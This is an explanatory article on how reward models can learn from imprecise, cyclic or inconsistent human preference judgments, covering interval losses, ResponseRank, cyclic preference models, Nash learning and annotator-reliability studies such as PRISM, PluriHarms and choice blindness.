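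Analysts also use ranges in fuzzy preference relations, where a degree of 0.6 to 0.7 for A over B means 0.3 to 0.4 for B over A. *Goal programming approaches to deriving interval fuzzy preference relations* defines both additive and multiplicative consistency for them. Cavallo and Brunelli use a multiplicative rule, which combines two degrees p and q as

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Unlike additive transitivity, this rule agrees with the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer could work directly with ranges of choice probabilities. If A beats B 60–70% of the time and B beats C 60–80% of the time, A should beat C 69–90% of the time.

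### When no scores fit

Islam and colleagues consider an analyst who discovers a contradiction after the expert has left, which is the usual situation with training data. They use goal programming to find the scores that break the stated bounds by the smallest total amount. Their example comes from Kress, who had used it to show that Arbel's remedy for contradictory ranges could fail.

| Pair | Stated range | Fitted ratio |
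|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 to 2 | 0.67 |
| A against C | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| A against D | 2 to 3 | 3.33 |
| B against C | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| B against D | 4 to 5 | 5 |
| C against D | 6 to 8 | 1.67 |

The fitted scores are 0.303, 0.455, 0.152 and 0.091. They satisfy three ranges and violate the other three, by a total of 0.58. By this method, the range for C against D is the most likely slip, and changing it to 2–3 reduces the total to 0.20. If the expert stands by the original answers, Islam and colleagues would use the first set of scores.

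The method measures violations in units of weight, so it penalises the same disagreement about a ratio less when both items have low scores. The fit can therefore neglect those items. *A goal programming method for obtaining interval weights* raises a different objection, that imprecise judgments should produce a range for each weight instead of a single value.

### Turning a range into a training loss

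Taking logarithms removes the dependence on weight and gives constraints on score differences, which are what a reward model learns:

ln l ≤ s(i) − s(j) ≤ ln u

Let d be the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. One possible loss is

max(0, ln l − d)² + max(0, d − ln u)²

The range 2 to 4 becomes 0.69 to 1.39. The loss is 0 for a score gap of 1, 0.48 for a gap of 0 and 0.38 for a gap of 2. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it stops pushing the scores apart once the gap is large enough.

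A probabilistic version assumes that the annotator perceives the gap with a random error from the logistic distribution and reports the range it falls in:

−ln[σ(ln u − d) − σ(ln l − d)]

If the range runs from 1 to infinity, this reduces to −ln σ(d), the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A binary label is thus an interval judgment that gives the direction of the preference but not its strength. A tie could be a range such as 1/2 to 2, which would pull the scores together.

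Both losses are derived from Arbel's constraints and are untested. How strongly people say they prefer an option is not the same as how often they choose it, so a developer would also have to multiply ln l and ln u by a scale factor learned in training, perhaps a separate one for each annotator.

### Graded labels and how stable they are

Graded labels give ranges without requiring annotators to state numbers. A developer could treat "slightly better" as a reward gap between 0 and a threshold t, and "much better" as a gap above t, with t estimated during training. A simpler method subtracts a margin m from the gap d for strong preferences, making the loss −ln σ(d − m). This pushes the gap higher for "much better" but sets no upper limit on the gap for "slightly better".

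*A new scaling MCDA procedure putting together pairwise comparison tables* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2019) describes another way for decision analysts to grade preferences. People put blank cards between two items to show how far apart they are. No blank card means one unit of difference, one card means two units, and so on. Units add up along a ranking, so they translate directly into score differences. The method also accepts ranges and missing entries.

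Grades are useful only if their meaning is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reported a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. They chose from five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

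| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few judgments a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.17, even ignoring that the judgments came from only ten people). The scoring also makes "much better" judgments look more stable, because they have to shift two steps, to "about the same", to count as changing sides, while "slightly better" judgments have to shift only one.

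A retest like this could help calibrate grades, because it links how strongly annotators say they prefer a response to how often they choose it. If there were no ties and each annotator picked the better response with the same probability p on both occasions, the agreement rate would be p² + (1 − p)². The observed rates would then imply a p of about 71% for "slightly" and 85% for "much", or score gaps of 0.9 and 1.7. These values are rough, but a larger retest could provide the ranges that an interval loss needs.

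*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* keeps only the "much better" pairs, 291 of the 673 comparisons in which participants stated a preference. Its model predicts 72.8% of these choices correctly, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge that was not trained on them. The discarded pairs may still contain information. If annotators choose the same side 71% of the time, a "slightly better" label is weak evidence but still much more informative than a coin toss.

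### Inferring strength from other signals

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid asking annotators how strong their preferences are by using signals that tend to accompany a strong preference, such as a quick answer. Since some people answer faster than others, the method uses response times only to rank comparisons made by the same annotator.

Suppose an annotator makes three choices, in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks them from fastest to slowest, assuming that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. It then adds a fixed item with a gap d of zero at the end. Training maximises the probability of this ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places from the top and picks each next comparison with probability proportional to e^d.

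If the reward model's gaps for the three choices are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the loss is 1.84. If the gaps are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7, so that the slowest choice has the largest gap, the loss is 3.27. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it ignores which choice was faster. With a single comparison, the ResponseRank and Bradley–Terry losses are identical, so developers can mix data with and without a strength signal.

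In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses. Each comparison has four annotations, along with response times and a "slight" or "clear" strength. They trained each version 30 times and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2:

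- Ranking comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. It matched Bradley–Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Ranking by stated strength raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- Ranking by response time performed poorly.

Agreement among annotators was the best signal and the closest to what Bradley–Terry scores mean, since it is a frequency of choice. It is also expensive, because each pair needs several annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate strength, mark categories and write justifications. They attribute the weak result for stated strength partly to noisy self-reports and partly to imbalanced labels, because a ranking needs comparisons with different strengths.

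Some of the benefit came from the ranking loss itself. On held-out MultiPref data, even random strength rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline, though they didn't help on RewardBench 2. Kaufmann and colleagues also used ResponseRank to train agents in simulated control tasks. The agents generally did better, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Letting people say "cannot compare"

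A person gives a wide range when they don't know how much better one response is. Someone may instead feel that a single scale doesn't apply, because one response is much more accurate and the other much kinder. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let experts choose among four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Developers commonly discard incomparable pairs, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that two objectives conflict.

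Their reward is a list of d numbers, one for each objective. If δ is the list of differences between the two options, the four labels get these scores:

- First better: half the sum of δ
- Second better: minus half the sum of δ
- Equal: a constant α
- Incomparable: γ · √d · SD(δ) + β

SD is the standard deviation, which is large when the objectives disagree. The constant γ sets the sensitivity to conflict, and β the general tendency to answer "incomparable". The probability of each label is proportional to e raised to its score. With two objectives, α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives:

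| Lead on accuracy and on kindness | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 95% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the sum of the objectives would predict 50% in both of the last two rows.

The extra label makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large and very small differences can have a convex loss for all four labels. Two incomparable responses remain incomparable when they swap places, so differences of (4, −4) and (−4, 4) fit the label equally well, but their midpoint, (0, 0), fits it badly. Training can therefore settle on a suboptimal solution. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with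 more data.

Comparisons also can't fully reveal the separate objectives. With two objectives, the data determine everything except the scale of the conflict between them and which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well. The sum of the objectives can always be recovered, so this ambiguity doesn't affect a developer who only wants a policy that maximises the sum. Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory in a small grid world, which is very different from judging essays or medical advice.

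The "incomparable" label is also ambiguous. People may choose it because the objectives conflict, because the question is unclear, or because they don't understand the answers. The model covers only conflict, so it would treat an annotator's confusion about a medical answer as a trade-off between objectives.

### The annotator's range and the model's confidence interval

Uncertainty-aware reward models, such as those studied in PURM and RewardUQ, output a range or distribution of scores for a response. The spread of these scores reflects the model's uncertainty, whereas an interval judgment reflects how vague one person is about one comparison.

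Annotators' imprecision and the model's uncertainty can differ in either direction. If a thousand annotators all say that A is between one and two times as good as B, a model can assign almost all its probability to that range, but the judgments don't show where in the range the ratio lies. Annotators may also give precise judgments about recipes, and a model trained on those judgments should still be uncertain about contracts. More data of the right kind narrows the model's interval, but it doesn't make an annotator's vague opinion precise.

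Comparing two model intervals can mislead for the same reason as comparing two weight ranges. Suppose each response's score has a standard deviation of 1, but the errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both scores depend on an uncertain estimate of how hard the prompt is. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The intervals may overlap heavily even when the model gives a fairly high probability that one response is better.

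### Where imprecise judgments stop helping

Wide ranges rarely contradict one another, so an annotator can look consistent by being vague. Someone who answers "between 1/9 and 9" for every pair passes every feasibility test but tells the developer almost nothing. Cavallo and Brunelli therefore pair their consistency index with an index of indeterminacy. One such measure, from earlier work they cite, is the geometric mean of u/l over the ranges. It is 2.6 for the expert's stated ranges, 1.5 after tightening, and 81 for the annotator who always answers "between 1/9 and 9".

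One annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and a confident annotator may give narrow ranges without being more accurate. Ranking strengths within each annotator, as ResponseRank does, removes differences in how people use the scale but requires several comparisons from each person. It also discards any real difference in how much annotators care about the answers.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that explicit strength labels take additional effort, and a range requires two numbers instead of the single click needed for a binary choice. Salo and Hämäläinen expect ranges to save work, because the best alternative may become clear before the person has finished making judgments. That works for a family choosing a car, where every answer concerns the same few alternatives. In a typical preference dataset, each pair of responses stands alone, so no other judgments can narrow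 its range. A developer may learn more by using the extra time to collect a judgment on another pair.

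## Cycles as real preferences that a model should keep

A preference cycle can accurately record what a person or a population wants, but a single score cannot represent it, and most of these methods treat whatever the score misses as error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes transitivity, which the usual models impose, as a decisive disadvantage. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* goes further and argues that theorists adopted transitivity because it suits their mathematics, not because they had observed it in people.

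### Switching attributes when a difference is small

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described how a careful person can have circular preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable, so when two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer picks the more experienced one. For larger gaps, the employer picks the candidate with the higher score.

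| Candidate | Intelligence score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

A beats B and B beats C on experience, because the candidates in each pair are only three points apart in intelligence. C beats A on intelligence, because they are six points apart. The employer would give the same answers next week, so asking again would not remove the cycle. An annotator who judges answers first on accuracy, and on tone when they seem about equally accurate, could produce the same pattern.

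Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, which ran in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Students saw the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences hard to judge. Eight of 18 students showed the expected pattern in a pretest and went on to judge every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of them produced cycles in the predicted direction. One student chose the higher payoff in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched this student's neighbouring choices would predict that the student would choose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one 99.7% of the time.

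In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. One student whose choices formed cycles first said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After hearing the rule, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". This is a problem for the decision analyst's practice of going back to the expert. Tversky cites evidence that people tend to change their answers when they see that they have contradicted themselves, and they may do so even if they were following a rule they would defend.

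Researchers have disputed these cycles ever since. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, recount that Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's statistical test in 1985 and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. The cycles could also arise if each student had a consistent ranking that changed from time to time. In that case, the percentages of choices for "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" could not total more than 200%, because any ranking of the three items agrees with at most two of these statements. For the student above, three of the gambles give 70%, 60% and 85%, a total of 215%. In 2014, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against changing rankings for three of the eight students, and against transitive majority choices for six.

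Other experiments also give mixed evidence. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes work by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they observed reflected real intransitive preferences rather than noise. Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes, and that very few show the cycles predicted by a rule related to Tversky's. The pattern also depends on the options offered. When Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, the number of students who showed it fell from 13 of 36 to six. His mechanism is therefore most plausible when responses are close together on the most important attribute, as several answers from the same model often are.

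### How often majorities form cycles

Majorities can form cycles even if nobody switches attributes, as in the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how likely such cycles are when there are many responses. They prove that, if no vote is tied, some reward can order every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Ordering pairs this way is a weaker requirement than fitting the Bradley–Terry model, because the reward has to match only the direction of each preference.

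Suppose that at least three annotators each have a strict ranking of *n* responses, and that each ranking is an independent random draw in which every order is equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The case of three annotators shows why. With three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, which is 5.6%. With four responses, the chance is 17%. A hundred responses contain 33 separate triads, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one is no lower than 1 − (17/18)³³, or 85%.

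The theorem also holds if better responses tend to rank higher. Each response has a weight λ, and annotators rank responses from the top down, picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within a fixed range, and the constants now depend on that range and on the number of annotators.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to capture human preferences fully. But under the weighted version, an annotator ranks i above j with probability λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weights differ and the panel is large enough, the majority will order the responses by weight, without cycles. The theorem's cycles arise because a fixed number of annotators judge more and more responses of similar quality. If those annotators are a sample from a larger population, a reward model should ignore such cycles.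 Under the theorem, a single cycle among a hundred responses is also a failure, even if the scores agree with almost every majority.

Lasting disagreement between groups is a better argument for population cycles, because recruiting more annotators doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues randomly chose what share of a population holds each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the populations generated this way had a majority cycle. The 200% limit also applies to crowds. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the total is 210%, so consistent rankings alone cannot explain the result.

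### Splitting comparisons into scores and a cyclic part

HodgeRank, the least-squares method of Jiang and colleagues, measures how much a single score leaves out. It splits the log-odds into differences between scores and a cyclic part, in which each item's gains and losses cancel. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 67% and C to A 52.5%, their preferences form a cycle that giving each item a single score can't reproduce.

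| Pair | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The log-odds sum to 1.8 around the loop, so each pair has a cyclic part of 0.6. Scores of 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C fit the rest. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the log-odds: 0.42 + 1.08 = 1.50. The cyclic part is 72% of the total. A developer who saw only the scores would expect people to prefer A to C 62% of the time, but a small majority prefers C.

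With more items, Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part again into a curl flow, which captures contradictions within triads, and a harmonic flow, which captures those that appear only around longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is within triads, they suggest trusting the ranking on a coarse scale but not a fine one. Diners may not agree on how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, or hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, yet nearly all may prefer the luxury foods to the fast food. By analogy, a reward model could reliably separate good answers from bad ones even if its ranking of the good ones meant little.

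### Storing the cyclic part in an embedding

A model can keep the cyclic part if it gives each response more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed the General Preference Model (GPM), which gives each response an embedding v. With two numbers per response, the predicted log-odds of i over j are

s(i, j) = v₁(i) · v₂(j) − v₂(i) · v₁(j)

Longer embeddings add one such term for each further pair of numbers. Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

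Each two-number embedding can be drawn as an arrow from a central point. The formula then equals the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j. A response beats those whose arrows lie within the next half-turn anticlockwise and loses to those in the other half. Three arrows 120° apart therefore form a cycle, and with lengths of 0.83 they reproduce the 0.6s in the table. If every response's second number is 1, the formula reduces to v₁(i) − v₁(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

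A classifier that reads both responses together can also represent cycles, but it needs at least 4,950 runs to compare every pair among 100 responses, while GPM needs 100, one for each response. The classifier's prediction may also change with the order of the two responses.

Zhang and colleagues built cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of model responses with ratings on several attributes. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50–63% for Bradley–Terry reward models. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry could not have exceeded 67%. The result shows that GPM can learn cycles that researchers put into the data, but not that annotators' preferences contain them.

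On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, GPM raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a model of 2 billion parameters and from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train policies. In the last round of one run with the smaller model, GPM raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4-turbo from 44.2% to 48.3%. But the policy's answers were 20% longer, and its length-corrected win rate fell from 42.2% to 37.7%.

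GPM's extra freedom also lets it fit noise. If chance produces a cycle among three equally good responses, a Bradley–Terry fit correctly predicts 50% for every pair. GPM can instead match all three choices, and its training loss keeps falling as it predicts them with more confidence.

### Adding a score back

GPM has difficulty when one response is clearly the best and the others form a cycle. With two-number embeddings this is impossible, because three arrows that form a cycle never all lie within the same half-turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer embeddings can represent some of these cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which GPM fails. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score:

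s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

Here r is the score, and the matrix W makes the last term, the cyclic one, change sign when i and j are swapped. All embeddings have length 1, and the model learns from the prompt how strongly to weight the cyclic term. In the example above, scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 and three evenly spaced arrows reproduce all three percentages. The cyclic term is at most 0.69 in this example, so a fourth response with a score of 1.5 would beat the other three wherever its arrow pointed.

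Huang and colleagues compared the models on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which a model must pick the best of four responses. The table shows the average accuracy of each model's best version.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

GPM's advantage on the older test almost disappears here. HRC leads by about one point, but small design changes can shift the score by nearly as much. One version of the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 70.67% to 71.25% when Huang and colleagues stopped requiring embeddings to have length 1, although the theory relies on that requirement. They also cite HRC's results on prompts with several correct answers, where the larger model rose from 73.53% to 74.51%, a difference of one prompt out of 102.

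Tests of whether a model picks the best response contain no cycles, so they can't show whether it has captured cyclic preferences. HRC's extra numbers may help it on these tests for other reasons. The theory behind HRC requires the embeddings to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic term probably contains some of the ordinary ranking. A developer therefore can't use the term's size to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

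### What a policy should do when there is no best response

If preferences are cyclic, repeatedly switching to an answer people prefer to the current one can leave them with an answer they like less than the first. Tversky describes a buyer who starts with a $2,089 car and accepts one accessory after another because each seems worth its price. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and would rather have the original. A policy trained only to beat its previous version could go wrong in the same way.

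*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a different goal. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to y′. The preference for policy π over policy π′ is the average of this probability when π writes y and π′ writes y′. Training then looks for

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In practice, developers add the usual KL penalty, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this also makes the solution unique.

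In the three-response example without a penalty, the Nash policy writes A 39.6% of the time, B 5.9% and C 54.5%. Against this mixture, each response wins half the time. A policy that maximised the score would always write A, and a rival that always wrote C would beat it 52.5% of the time. The Nash policy writes C most often even though C has the lowest score, because C loses only to B, and B loses to A so often that the policy rarely writes B.

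Developers approximate this solution with self-play. The policy writes several responses, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other responses, and training makes the policy more likely to produce the frequent winners. Huang and colleagues begin with HRC's scores alone and gradually add the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, the resulting policy had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for self-play with GPM and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry. GPT models judged the responses, so the gain doesn't show that the policy serves people with cyclic preferences better.

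Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty or ties, the Nash policy mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others by majority vote. If the three annotators in the Condorcet paradox all rank a fourth response second, it beats each of the others by two to one, and the Nash policy always writes it. This is a good result because the fourth response is a compromise. But the policy would also always write a response that beat every rival by 51% to 49%, so the method protects minorities only when majorities form a cycle.

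Mixing does not satisfy people better, either. In the three-annotator cycle, the Nash policy writes each response a third of the time. Whichever it writes, two of the three annotators would have preferred the same alternative. People may accept this variation in poems, but a medical assistant that gives different advice each time could be worse than one that always gives the same acceptable answer, whichever that is. If the developer knows who is asking, giving each annotator their favourite would be better for all three, but a preference model trained on pooled votes can't do that.

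In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They also prove that Nash learning gives nearly the same policy as reward-based training when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. In one natural algorithm, the first step almost matches training on each response's average preference over the starting model's responses, and the second step captures most of the correction for cycles. The extra effort is therefore worthwhile only if the cyclic part of real comparisons is large.

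### Scoring attributes separately

Decision analysts can avoid some cycles by scoring accuracy, brevity, tone and other attributes separately, rather than asking which response is better overall. They then add up the weighted scores, as Saaty's family did with its houses. Each response gets its own total, so the resulting preferences are always transitive. For the three job candidates, the order is A, B, C if a year of experience is worth more than 1.5 points of intelligence, and C, B, A if it is worth less.

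Tversky proved how little room there is between this method and cycles. Suppose a person compares x and y on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds the results:

x is preferred to y if Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0

Here uᵢ is the value of an option on attribute i, and φᵢ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. With three or more attributes, this rule is transitive for every set of options only if all the φᵢ are linear, in which case the rule is equivalent to adding up weighted scores. Anyone who gives small differences less than proportional weight on just one of three attributes will therefore produce a cycle for some set of options. With two attributes, the rule is transitive for every set of options only if the φᵢ are the same function apart from a change of units.

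Separate scores remove the cycles that come from switching attributes, as well as those produced by an annotator who always picks the response that wins on two criteria out of three. How developers present the responses may also matter. Tversky expected people to evaluate options as wholes when they see the options one at a time, and to compare them attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one at a time. Scoring takes more work, though. *Measurements of Rationality* points out that it requires people to process all the relevant information, while shortcuts like the employer's let them skip some of it.

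Cycles between people remain, even if everyone agrees on the attribute scores.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If one annotator cares only about accuracy, another only about brevity and a third only about tone, their majority votes form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Equal weights give every response a total of 6. Other weights can produce a winner, but two of the three annotators will still prefer another response to it. Huang and colleagues point out that reward models that score several attributes, such as ArmoRM, cannot represent a cycle either, because they add the scores at the end.

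Attribute scores preserve the reason for the disagreement, so a developer can use different weights for different users. This works only if people agree on the scores. If they disagree about which of several answers is kindest, the comparisons on kindness can also form a cycle.

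## Inconsistent labels as failed measurements

Anyone who treats a preference cycle as either an error to repair or a taste to keep assumes that the annotator had a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have none. Developers should therefore ask what such labels measure before asking whether they reflect noise or preference.

Survey researchers encountered this problem in the 1960s. Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related, as if many people had answered at random. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who must score every response on the screen can easily produce one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences when one response is clearly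 better, but they worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### Four kinds of response

They sort labels into four types. In each example below, one PRISM annotator scored the same response more than once, out of 100.

| Type | What happened | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference and answered anyway | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
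| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a judgment on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator had a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

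To help tell the types apart, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the positions of the two responses, or ask about the same value through several different items. Different answers to a repeated item suggest a non-attitude, while different answers to a reworded one suggest a constructed preference. A preference that changes when the positions are swapped suggests that the annotator is taking shortcuts.

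All four checks miss an annotator who misreads the question the same way every time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will stick to their own answer when a comparison is repeated, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. To detect this, developers would have to interview annotators or test statistically whether groups interpret the same question differently.

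Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types need different treatment. They are replying to the objection that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for random choice, and that adding a noise level for each annotator could reduce the influence of erratic people. Training on a weak preference makes sense if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, but if the choice follows the wording of the prompt, the reward model learns to respond to wording.

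### What the tests on PRISM and PluriHarms found

To measure how common the problem is, the paper looks at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator and calls a pair inconsistent if the two scores differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, found 54.9% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent, so the PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

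In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because their method asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. PRISM participants also scored several models' responses side by side, so the same greeting could look better or worse depending on the other responses.

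For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to compare, giving 673 observations, of which 240 (35.7%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On those pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

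The other four pairs contained a real difference, such as a more graphic description of cruelty. In 7.9% of the observations of these pairs, the annotator rated the worse prompt at least 16 points lower. But the 240 inconsistent observations also include about 106 in which the annotator rated the worse prompt clearly higher, even though the detailed analysis counts these as consistent. The "equivalent" pairs are also open to dispute. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators may have agreed that "ignoring alarms" made the first one worse.

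### Where the 18.6% and the 13 points come from

The paper's best-known results are that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification of 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13 points. They rest on a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, the ratio is

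variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that annotator's ratings were drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole set. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The filter split the annotators at the median ratio and removed the less consistent ones, about half of the total. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. If the halves were the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

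The paper classified each prompt by repeatedly drawing five annotators and calling the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the classification of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. These add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which is apparently the source of the reported figure. If so, removing just the inconsistent annotators would have changed 17 classifications, or 11.3%. Removing a random half might also change some borderline classifications, but the paper doesn't give that comparison.

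The ratio itself is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that run from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. An annotator who judges each prompt on its merits might rate five prompts in every theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a ratio of about 1. Another might rate every child-harm prompt about 90 and every privacy prompt about 20, regardless of content, which gives a ratio near zero. Filtering by the ratio would keep the second annotator and remove the first. The strong correlation between consistency and high harm ratings (r = −0.65 with the ratio) could therefore come from people who rate whole topics as harmful.

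Li and colleagues interpret disagreement as a difference in values. In their data, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, although most of the variance came from the prompts. Differences in values and unstable judgments could therefore both contribute substantially to the disagreement.

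The repeated items are good evidence that some annotators contradict themselves on identical content. The evidence that this distorts training is much weaker, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After some choices, Wu showed participants the chosen response on a new page and asked them to justify it in writing. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

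Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went undetected.

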